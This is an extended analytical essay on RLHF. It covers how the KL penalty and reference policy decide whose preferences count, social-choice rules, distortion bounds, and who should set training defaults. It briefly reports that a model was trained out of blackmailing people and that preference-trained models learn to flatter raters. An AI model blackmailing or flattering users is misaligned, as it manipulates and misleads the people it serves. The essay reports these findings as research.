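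OpenAI has reported better results. According to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), its researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness, and saw improvement across several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others, so how well the training worked depended on the starting model. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for the other models and that newer models had less room to improve.

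### Similar scores and different values

A clear counterexample to the engineering view would be a pair of models that score equally on engineering measures but differ in their values. Christian and colleagues come close to providing one. They call their result a case of model multiplicity, in which models perform similarly on a benchmark but disagree on individual cases. Such disagreements often come from the random seed, but in this study they varied with the model family, and the pattern held across several versions and a wide range of sizes.

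The counterexample is incomplete. The public models had similar but not identical RewardBench results. For instance, the developer Skywork's Gemma-based model ranked fourth and its Llama-based model eleventh, and the Gemma-based model was more than three times as large. The controlled runs removed differences in data and settings, but the runs were small. Christian and colleagues also did not train policies on their reward models to see whether users would notice a difference.

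Even so, the evidence weakens the engineering view's claim that values enter only through the preference data and the developer's specification. Reward models trained on the same data had different leanings, so a developer who chose between them by leaderboard position would also have chosen a leaning without knowing it.

The best-supported part of the view is that developers can measure an inherited leaning and change it, as Anthropic did with blackmail. But almost everyone agrees that an AI should not blackmail people, so the researchers knew which change would be an improvement. Developers cannot use a benchmark to determine how much weight a model should give to freedom compared with love. A developer addressing the difference between Llama and Gemma has to decide whether to make one more like the other, aim for something in between, or leave both alone.

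A model's preference for one word over another may be harmless in itself, but a similar leaning could affect the advice it gives. Suppose a user is deciding whether to take a good job abroad or stay near ageing parents. A model that leans toward agency might encourage the move slightly more often than one that leans toward communion, though both could give thoughtful, accurate advice that a judge would rate equally highly. Whether the one-word results predict such differences is still unknown.

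### A test on a frontier model

A decisive experiment would need at least two frontier-scale base models trained on different text but otherwise as similar as possible. A laboratory would run each through its full training process with the same preference data, specification and settings, and repeat every run with several random seeds. Both sides would agree beforehand on the engineering measures, including how close two scores must be to count as a tie.

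Raters from different backgrounds would then compare long answers to questions like the one about the job abroad, without knowing which model wrote them. The laboratory would also repeat the experiment with increasing amounts of preference data. The engineering view would be right about starting models if, with amounts of data that developers already use, the gap between base models shrank to the size of the gap between runs with different random seeds. It would be wrong if a consistent gap remained between models that tied on every agreed measure.

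It would also help to train a policy from the first base model with a reward model built from the second, and vice versa. This would show how much of a leaning comes through the reward model and how much through the policy's starting point and the KL penalty.

Outsiders can't run this experiment on commercial models because they lack access to the base models and often don't know which one a product came from. A laboratory could run a simpler version whenever it replaces its base model, by training the old and new models on the same preference data. The new model would usually be more capable, so the two might not score equally, but the laboratory would learn whether the advice given to users had changed along with the base model.

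## How the reference policy decides whose preferences count

Suppose a laboratory removed every inherited leaning from its reward model, so that the scores matched people's preferences exactly. Even in this best case for the engineering view, the KL penalty would tie the trained model to its reference policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that this alone can give some people's preferences much more weight than others'.

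### Why the trained model departs from the vote

Xiao and colleagues call a policy "preference matching" if it gives each answer in proportion to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward. If 70% of people prefer B to A, such a policy gives B 70% of the time when choosing between the two. The RLHF solution usually doesn't. It multiplies the reference policy's odds by exp(gap/β), and the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds in the vote, so

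odds of B after training = odds of B under the reference × (odds of B in the vote)^(1/β)

At β = 1, the trained model matches the vote only if the reference policy is evenly split between the two answers. This is why the model in the earlier example gave the answer preferred by 70% of voters only 21% of the time. Stopping training early can reduce the effect, but the training target still differs from the vote.

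In preference collapse, a minority's answer almost disappears. A lopsided reference policy can cause this, because an answer that starts with a probability near zero tends to stay there. So can a small β, which raises the odds in the vote to a high power (1/β). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and β is 0.1, a vote of 80 to 20 produces a model that gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

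Slocum and colleagues also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the rewards matched those shares, a model trained with the same settings would give the minimum-wage answer more than 99.99% of the time.

At such values of β, the reference policy usually matters little when a large majority prefers one answer. It matters most where people are closely divided, as they are on many political questions. If people prefer B by only 52 to 48, setting β to 0.1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of B by just 2.2, so if the reference policy gives B 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 20% of the time. The model can also favor the minority's answer despite a large majority, if the majority's answer is rare enough under the reference policy.

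Very lopsided reference models seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each of many prompts and found that the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Ten extra words, each with a probability of one in four, make an answer about a million times less likely. But comparing single texts probably overstates the problem, because users care more about which view they get than about its exact wording, and a view's probability is the total across all the ways of wording it.

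### Other penalties

KL measures how far a policy has moved from its reference. It belongs to a large family of such measures called f-divergences, which average some function f of the ratio π/π₀ over the reference policy's answers. Xiao and colleagues considered whether another f-divergence would remove the bias.

It would not. By the same reasoning as for KL, r − β f′(π/π₀) must have the same value for every answer at the optimum. Solving for π gives

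π = π₀ × (some increasing function of r)

The developer's choice of divergence determines the function applied to the reward, which is the exponential for KL. Because this function depends only on the reward, it can't cancel the reference policy, which still multiplies the result. Other divergences are worse than KL in one respect, because they generally don't reproduce the vote even when the reference policy is uniform and β is 1.

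Xiao and colleagues then worked backwards from the result they wanted. Suppose the developer adds some function R(π) to the reward of each answer. The condition for an optimum becomes

r + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant

Preference matching requires r to equal ln π plus a constant. Substituting this gives an equation that one can integrate directly, because R + πR′ is the derivative of πR. The solution is R = −ln π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −ln π over a policy's answers is its entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. A developer who wants the model to match the vote should therefore reward entropy with a weight of exactly 1 and drop the reference policy.

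Even rewarding entropy doesn't remove the prior. Xiao and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a KL penalty with β at 1 and a reference policy that makes every possible answer equally likely. For a language model, the possible answers include every string of word fragments, nearly all of which are gibberish. When they trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, this way, it failed to write natural text, and its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next fragment) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty.

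The working version brings back the reference model, using the entropy term for answers whose probability under that model exceeds a threshold and the ordinary KL term for the rest. This is a sensible way to exclude gibberish, but the reference policy then also determines which answers compete on equal terms. A view that rarely appears in the reference model's outputs could fall below the threshold along with the gibberish.

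Slocum and colleagues proposed a more gradual change. The KL penalty is the sum of two terms, one that rewards varied answers and one that rewards answers the reference policy finds likely. Ordinary RLHF gives both the weight β. If the developer gives the first its own weight, α, the solution becomes

odds of B after training = (odds of B under the reference)^(β/α) × (odds of B in the vote)^(1/α)

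With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the model in the earlier example would give B 65% of the time instead of 99.8%, which is close to the 70% who prefer it. The five-point gap comes from the reference policy.

### Tests on two small models

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues tested their working version on OPT-1.3B and Meta's Llama-2-7B, using a public set of 112,000 human comparisons. For each test prompt, they generated two answers and measured the KL divergence between the trained model's split and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. The table gives their best result at each setting.

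| Model | β | Mismatch with the usual KL penalty | Mismatch with preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

In the headline results, the mismatch fell by 29% for Llama, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41% for OPT, from 1.16 to 0.68. It fell in every row, but most of it remains, even though in theory it should vanish. With the usual penalty and β at 1, Llama had barely moved from its reference policy by the end of training, so its large mismatch is close to the reference model's own.

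Some side effects are harder to explain. At β = 1, the preference-matching version of Llama wrote answers more than twice as long as the standard version's. It also had lower entropy, which is odd because the method rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have narrowed the model's choices. This was early work on small models, and it measured agreement with a reward model rather than with people. It supports the claim that the penalty affects the split, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot.

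### How much the average user loses

A method can be judged by whether it satisfies users on average, as well as by whether it matches the vote. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines whether preference training meets this standard. It assumes that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in scores replaced by s times the gap in that person's own utilities. The factor s, written β in the paper, is the sharpness of people's choices. When s is near zero, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always pick the answer they value more. If someone choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the worst 1% of the time, s is about 4.6.

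The distortion of a method is the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as the best permitted policy, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose about 19% of people get a utility of 1 from one answer and nothing from the rest. The other 81% get nothing from that answer and 0.1 from each of the rest. The first answer has more than twice the average utility of any other, but with s at 4.6 it wins only about half its comparisons. Its supporters care ten times as much as everyone else. Their preference raises their chance of choosing it from 50% to 99%, while everyone else's weaker preference lowers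 theirs from 50% to 39%. The data look the same as if everyone were indifferent, so no method could identify the best answer from them.

Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Nash learning sets up a game between two policies instead of using reward scores. Each policy produces an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The method looks for an equilibrium, which is a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), Munos and colleagues liked the method partly because it can produce more varied answers than reward-based training.

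| Method | Distortion if any policy is allowed | Distortion if the policy must stay near a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF | At least about s, at most about s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s |

These are approximations for large s, and they assume unlimited data. At s = 4.6, the exact formula gives a distortion of at most 2.34 for Nash learning, so users get at least 43% of the best achievable average. Without a reference policy, the bound for RLHF is about 5.5, which guarantees users about 18% of the best average. When the policy has to stay near a reference, RLHF's distortion can be far larger than Nash learning's, and it has no upper limit if the developer selects the answers to compare in certain correlated ways.

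Nash learning's guarantee holds because the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. It could not win so often against that rival unless its own utility were a decent fraction of the rival's.

RLHF can fail badly because it has to summarise each answer in a single score. A small version of Gölz and colleagues' example uses three answers, X, Y and Z, with s = 4.6.

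| | Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose people prefer X to Y by about 70 to 30, but nearly all the comparisons in the data involve Z. Y beats Z 4.9% of the time, because a few people strongly prefer Y, and X beats Z 4.6% of the time, so the reward model scores Y slightly above X. Suppose also that the reference policy splits its answers between X and Y and almost never gives Z. The penalty for departing from the reference policy keeps RLHF from moving to Z, so it moves to Y. The average user gets a utility of 0.04 instead of the 0.21 that X would have provided, a distortion of about 5. Nash learning would compare X with Y directly and choose X.

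*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", based on an analysis of a version that clips rewards to limit extreme scores. Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the one by Gölz and colleagues. *Revisited* focuses on the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives before RLHF. This mismatch causes the harm in the example. Developers often have people compare answers that the reference model wrote, which should reduce the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Their exponential result shows what is possible and shouldn't be read as a forecast for ordinary training.

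### What the benchmark leaves out

The best answer for most people in the example is Z, which would give the average user a utility of 0.96. Nash learning gives them X, worth 0.21, but still achieves a perfect distortion of 1 because Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy *near the reference*. If the reference policy almost never gives the answer people want, every permitted policy does badly, and the loss doesn't count against any of them. If the model isn't allowed to move away from the reference policy at all, that policy has a distortion of 1, however bad it is.

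This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, since it would be unfair to mark a method down for a limit that somebody else imposed. But a low distortion is therefore no evidence that the developer chose a good reference policy.

The same limit can also affect groups unequally. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee for Nash learning to every group on a list that the developer supplies. The method gives different answers to different groups, which chatbots can do when they have information about their users. People may belong to several groups at once, and the amount of data the method needs grows only slowly with the number of groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, meaning that the best single policy for that group would have given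 it 8% more utility than it got. With ordinary Nash learning, the distortion averaged 1.28.

All the groups still share one reference policy and one limit on how far a policy may move from it. Suppose the reference policy produces A 90% of the time and B 10%, and that one group values only A and the other only B. If the limit is just loose enough for the first group to get A every time, the second group can get B at most 26% of the time. Both groups have a distortion of exactly 1, since each has the best policy available to it. But the first group is much better off, because the reference policy started closer to what it wanted.

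Loosening the limit or picking a better reference would help, but the developer would first have to notice which group the reference was failing. Neither the reward model's accuracy nor the distortion would reveal this.

### Whether a model should match the vote

Xiao and colleagues call the effect of the KL penalty a bias because it keeps the model from matching the population's split of preferences. Matching that split is itself a value choice, and often a poor one. If 10% of raters preferred an answer saying that vaccines cause autism, a model that matched the split would give that false answer to one in ten users who asked. If 10% preferred instructions for hurting somebody, it would provide them just as often.

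Xiao and colleagues partly accept this. They say that preference matching need only apply to prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion. But somebody has to decide which prompts those are. That is easy for the boiling point of water or the best pizza topping but not for the causes of crime, and people who disagree about a question often also disagree about whether it has a correct answer.

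Matching the vote can be a bad idea even for pure matters of taste. In the earlier case of blunt and gentle criticism, 70% of users prefer blunt. A model that is blunt at random 70% of the time suits a user with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Always being blunt would suit 70% of users, and asking first could suit nearly everyone. Proportions make sense for seats in a parliament, where the members sit together, but each chatbot user usually sees only one answer.

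Disagreement among raters may also be partly noise. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% in the Anthropic dataset they used and note that researchers attribute much of it to random error. Giving extra weight to the majority then helps cancel out individual mistakes, as a vote would. In their experiments, settings between ordinary training and full proportionality produced the best results.

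The argument for variety is stronger when a user can draw on many answers. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred attempts use one technique and 40% another. If only the less popular technique works, a model that has learned to use only the more popular one will fail however many times it tries. Another argument for variety is that a chatbot with millions of users could make a minority view harder to encounter if it almost never expresses that view.

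*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, treats matching the share of a population that holds each view as one of three aims. A model asked whether a city should expand car-free streets could instead set out the range of views people hold, or answer faithfully from a perspective the user specifies, such as that of someone with limited mobility. Whose views to match is a separate decision. Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can match a whole population perfectly while misrepresenting every group in it. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group favour a policy, a model that reverses the two figures still reports the correct overall split of 50 to 50.

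The objection therefore defeats the claim that preference matching is the neutral correction to RLHF, but the usual KL penalty is no more neutral. A developer's reason for thinking the majority should prevail on some question doesn't explain why the majority should prevail only when the reference policy already gives its answer often enough.

### Making the rule explicit

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision, offers many rules for doing so. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory's use in alignment and shows that developers already apply such rules, often without naming them.

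With enough data and no limits on what it can represent, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which critics say rewards blandness. Many developers also clean the data before training by reducing each set of conflicting judgments to the majority's choice, which replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule. The Copeland rule counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins, so it treats a 51% majority the same as a 90% one.

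| Rule | What it favours | Result when 70% prefer B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Answers that beat a random alternative most often | B gets the higher score |
| Copeland | Answers that win the most majority contests | B wins, as it would with 51% |
| Maximal lottery | A mix of answers that no other mix beats on average | B every time |
| Preference matching | Answers in proportion to their support | B 70% of the time |
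| Nash welfare | Answers with the highest product of people's utilities | Depends on how strongly people feel |

Without a KL penalty, Nash learning finds a maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so Nash learning does not protect a minority in a two-way vote. The lottery spreads probability across answers only when majorities form a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.

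Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, suits a developer who cares about how utility is distributed. It has little to do with Nash learning beyond the name. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare ranks the first answer higher because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. One comparison per person isn't enough to apply this rule, since an evenly split vote could mean that nobody cares or that two opposing camps feel strongly. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart. The choice of rule can therefore affect what data a developer needs to collect, so it is better to choose the rule before hiring raters.

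Developers can also avoid combining everyone's preferences into one score by training several reward models for different parts of the population. They can then show users several answers, look for a statement that most people accept, or pick the model that best fits what the user has said. Halpern and colleagues warn that fitting a model closely to each user may narrow what that person reads and reinforce their existing views.

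Some choices remain under any rule. With standard reward models, adding several rewordings of one answer to the comparisons can change the scores of the other answers. A known correction gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone must choose how to measure similarity, and so decide when two answers express the same view.

Nash learning also keeps the influence of the reference policy, because developers normally add a KL penalty. The equilibrium policy is again the reference policy multiplied by an exponential factor, but the factor depends on how often each answer wins instead of on a reward. With a penalty strength of 0.1 in Halpern and colleagues' version, the 70 to 30 vote multiplies the odds of B by about 7.4. The trained model then gives B 45% of the time if the reference policy gives it 10% of the time, and 88% if the reference policy gives it 50% of the time.

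## Who makes these choices and who should

With the same votes and the same penalty strength, a model can give the majority's answer 21% of the time under one reference policy and 70% of the time under another. Somebody has to choose the reference policy, and at present that is almost certainly the developer's own staff, though developers rarely say who made the choice or why.

### What developers have disclosed

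In the 2025 survey of six model families, Chalkidis asked ten questions. Three were about values: what objectives the developer selected, who decided they were appropriate, and which objective takes priority in a conflict. The other seven were about human data. They covered how the developer designed the comparisons, recruited the annotators who made them, chose the prompts, filtered the results, and used them in training. They also covered how much data the developer collected and whether it published any.

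Every developer pursued some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Researchers at Anthropic proposed these aims in 2021, partly because they were "simple and memorable". Chalkidis regards those researchers as an undeclared authority for the whole industry. Development teams most likely chose the objectives on their employers' behalf, but for half the model families, Chalkidis found no statement about who decided.

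Early teams wrote candidly about who makes these choices and who should, but later documents mostly omit such remarks. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The GPT-4 team acknowledged that its way of recruiting outside researchers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that the choice of objectives should not be left to researchers alone.

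Chalkidis found a few instructions on which values to put first when they conflict. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Meta told the people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first when a prompt was risky. Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness and adjusted the balance afterwards. The documents for Gemma and Qwen gave no ranking.

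The survey did not ask about β or the reference policy, which it mentions only in passing when summarizing how early teams trained their models. Chalkidis criticizes what the survey calls corporate alignment, so the omission suggests that even people who worry about developers' power tend to look for it in the objectives and the data. Chalkidis also graded the documents from 0 to 4 on each question and found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed high-quality information, and only about their early models.

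OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec "a shared framework for training, evaluation, and governance". It says the Spec contains both background values and explicit rules, and that OpenAI has a process for changing them. According to Chalkidis, the constitution for Anthropic's earlier Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives.

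Rules about behaviour are compatible with different training settings. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that its models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and concedes that people could interpret it in many ways. A model that wrote a weak essay for one side and a strong one for the other might comply under one interpretation but not another. Whoever sets the reference policy and β has some influence over which interpretation the finished model follows.

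### Three roles for annotators

Who should choose the prior depends partly on why developers ask people to compare answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have their own authority as representatives of the public, which gives the designers reason to follow even decisions they disagree with.

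Coyne writes about annotators and not about reference policies, but each role suggests a different owner for the prior.

If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the designers are entitled to choose the prior. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this group, because OpenAI preferred contractors who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. These designers may overrule any annotator they disagree with, and they can reasonably use a reference policy to do so. But the reference policy has to reflect their judgment. A model fine-tuned on answers they approved may do that, while a base model trained on internet text probably doesn't.

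If annotators supply evidence, the prior should be the best estimate available before collecting the data. The people who know most about the question should set it, such as doctors for drug doses or survey researchers for what people find offensive. Enough evidence should outweigh the prior, but collecting more comparisons does not weaken the KL penalty. A developer who treats annotators' judgments as evidence therefore needs some other reason for the penalty, such as known errors in the reward model.

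If annotators have authority, they are what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". This requires them to be a random or representative sample of the public, and probably requires the developer to agree to accept their decisions. The KL penalty then works like a supermajority rule. In the earlier example at β = 1, B needed 90% of the vote to appear half the time. If the reference policy had produced B 90% of the time instead of 10%, B would have needed only 10% of the vote to appear half the time. Members of real legislatures usually know which proposals need a supermajority, but here the threshold depends on how likely the reference policy already was to produce each response. Annotators with real authority would therefore also need to approve the reference policy, or at least settings that do not override their votes.

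A developer could object that somebody has to write the rules before a legislature can meet. Coyne accepts a version of this, arguing that designers can choose the values and the method of combining votes and still leave annotators independent, provided the designers do not interfere afterwards. This defence works better for β, a general rule, than for the reference policy, which already favours some answers over others on every particular question.

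Coyne also warns against "responsibility laundering", in which a developer tells the public that experts or representatives made a decision while keeping control of it. A developer that publicised a vote and then trained with a strong penalty for departing from its own model could be accused of this, even if it had copied the penalty from an earlier project without thinking about it.

Coyne recommends using different roles for different questions. The last column of the table extends the recommendation to the prior.

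| Question | Role of annotators | Who would set the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgment | The developer |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about community standards | People who study the community |
| Is this the right dose of a drug? | Evidence about facts | Medical experts |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | A representative panel |

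The standard objective can't allow for this division, because it applies one reference policy and one β to every prompt. A developer could train with a separate penalty for each kind of question, but someone would still have to sort the prompts and decide what happens when a question belongs to two kinds. Coyne acknowledges a similar difficulty in weighing one value against another, and replies that the same three options apply to the choice of who weighs them.

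### Leaving it to developers

Developers know how the settings interact and sometimes have to change them quickly. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference, which no outside committee could have done.

Coyne gives two further reasons for leaving choices to developers. The first is that companies have a stake in how their products talk to customers, because it involves their reputation and perhaps their own freedom of speech. Coyne thinks this counts most for matters of style and helpfulness. The second is that deferring to annotators gives designers an excuse for not interfering and may make it unclear who is to blame for a harmful answer, whereas a company that makes all the decisions is responsible for all the results.

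The main objection is that this gives a small, unrepresentative group power over what a very large number of people read. Chalkidis cites a 2023 finding by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues that preference-trained models tend to reflect the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes, while base models are closer to people with low incomes and moderate views. A developer who decides whether to measure the penalty from a base model or a preference-trained one may therefore be choosing between the opinions of two social groups, though the engineers probably see it as a decision about text quality.

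Chalkidis quotes a 2022 warning by the alignment researcher Jan Leike that if nobody acts, commercial incentives may end up determining how these questions about values are answered.

The argument from accountability also doesn't show that developers alone should make these choices. Carmakers are responsible for the safety of their cars although they don't write all the safety standards, and an AI developer could be responsible for a model whose default behaviour other people had helped to choose. The argument from expertise is stronger, but it applies mainly to achieving a given result and much less to deciding which result to aim for.

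### Asking the public

Public input could make a model's defaults better as well as more legitimate. Coyne points out that people often understand better than outsiders how a decision would harm them, so a varied group of annotators may notice harms that a developer's staff would miss.

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 experiment by Saffron Huang and colleagues in collaboration with Anthropic, about 1,000 US adults helped produce a set of principles for training a model. According to Chalkidis, the resulting model was less socially biased on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and more responsive on contentious topics. Chalkidis also thinks the exercise probably led Anthropic to add a principle on disability rights to Claude 3's constitution. In both Coyne's and Chalkidis's accounts, the public contributed to the principles but not to the training settings.

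OpenAI has consulted people outside the company several times. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes changes to the document partly to external feedback. OpenAI was also running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed some proposed rules and its models' behaviour.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to turn public opinion into changes to the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour was a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each, explained the ranking, and wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants did not read the Model Spec, and OpenAI did not ask them about a reference policy, a penalty strength or any other training setting.

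To compare the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the prompts and the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the document.

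OpenAI then used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the text and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as participants' wish that the model recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

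OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest as unworkable or contrary to principle. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec. It did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

By Coyne's criteria, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. They were not a random sample of the people affected, and OpenAI had not agreed to be bound by their rankings. OpenAI had some good reasons to keep the final decision. Participants judged each prompt in isolation, so they had no occasion to consider whether a rule that seemed harmless in one conversation might allow political manipulation on a large scale. But a company that decides which public preferences to accept still has most of the power the consultation was supposed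 to share.

A model's prior also affected the exercise. OpenAI notes that the ranking model's earlier training probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec, and that a different base model could change the automated proposals. The prior of an OpenAI model therefore helped determine which of the participants' comments on OpenAI's defaults counted as disagreement.

### A fixed floor

Some researchers think the public's preferences are the wrong target, however carefully developers collect them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in the workshop paper *Position*, propose a minimum standard that no majority could override. Under this standard, the model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

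People say they want accurate and honest answers, but raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Models trained on those ratings learn to flatter. Raters who lack expertise also favour long, fluent and confident answers. Kazeev and Phan would therefore judge accuracy by tests such as forecasting scores, and competence by results, such as whether a patient recovered. They believe that the floor describes what people want from AI on reflection, and that developers already accept the principle whenever they train a model not to repeat a common misconception.

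They treat the three limits as constraints that a model may not trade against usefulness. The model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It may not lie to a patient, even if the lie would make the patient more likely to take a useful medicine. It can always refuse, but should do so only when no useful answer satisfies every constraint.

So Kazeev and Phan disagree with Coyne about whether a model should say who won the 2020 election. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but would let a representative panel decide whether the model should state it, because a refusal also affects democratic debate. Under the fixed floor, the model should answer regardless of what the panel prefers, because a true, honest and lawful answer is available in most places.

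One objection is that the floor is less fixed than it sounds. Kazeev and Phan admit that absolute honesty is impractical, since users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch. They propose a standard somewhat higher than that of the surrounding society. Its exact strictness would depend on what users and institutions will tolerate, which a developer would presumably have to judge. Lawfulness raises a similar problem because laws differ. If a law requires a model to leave something out, Kazeev and Phan would have it comply and, if possible, disclose the omission. But if the law requires it to assert something false, the developer must either breach the floor by obeying or leave the market.

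A second objection is that fixed aims could hold back changes in people's values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values, updates it as the user changes, and pulls the user back toward it. Meanwhile, social conditions change, and with them the values that suit those conditions best. If the best values drift at a steady speed v, and one leaves out chance and differences between people, the equations imply that people's values trail behind by

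lag = (v/w) × (1 + a/u)

where w is how quickly people learn from experience, a is how strongly the assistant pulls, and u is how quickly it updates its picture. Without the assistant's pull, the lag is v/w. If a is 0.3 and u is 0.1, the lag is four times as long, and if the assistant never updates, it grows without limit.

The model assumes that assistants influence their users in this way. It concerns personal assistants, so it bears only indirectly on a fixed floor. Facts don't change when opinions do, and a requirement to respect the law allows the law to change. The objection seems more serious for a reference policy, which reflects the attitudes in old text and stays the same during training unless the developer replaces it.

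The larger problem with the floor is that it leaves so much undecided. In the RLHF formula, forbidding certain answers has the same effect as using a reference policy that gives them zero probability and keeps the others in their original proportions. If A and B are both accurate, honest and lawful, a model trained at β = 1 still gives B 21% of the time. Kazeev and Phan accept that the floor doesn't settle legitimate disagreements about values. They say, for example, that people could judge advice about education by its effect on earnings, independence or social cohesion, and that the user's goal should determine which. They also let a model's defaults vary with local convention when the context is missing. The reference policy has the most influence in those cases, so somebody other than the floor's designers would still have to choose it.

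### Leaving it to governments

A government can bind every developer in its country. Voters can also remove it, which gives it a much stronger claim to speak for the public than a panel of 1,000 people has. The US government has begun to use its power as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy.

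*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum by the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. Under its first principle, models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, they must be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies may ask a vendor about its training methods, but the memorandum does not mention reference policies or penalties.

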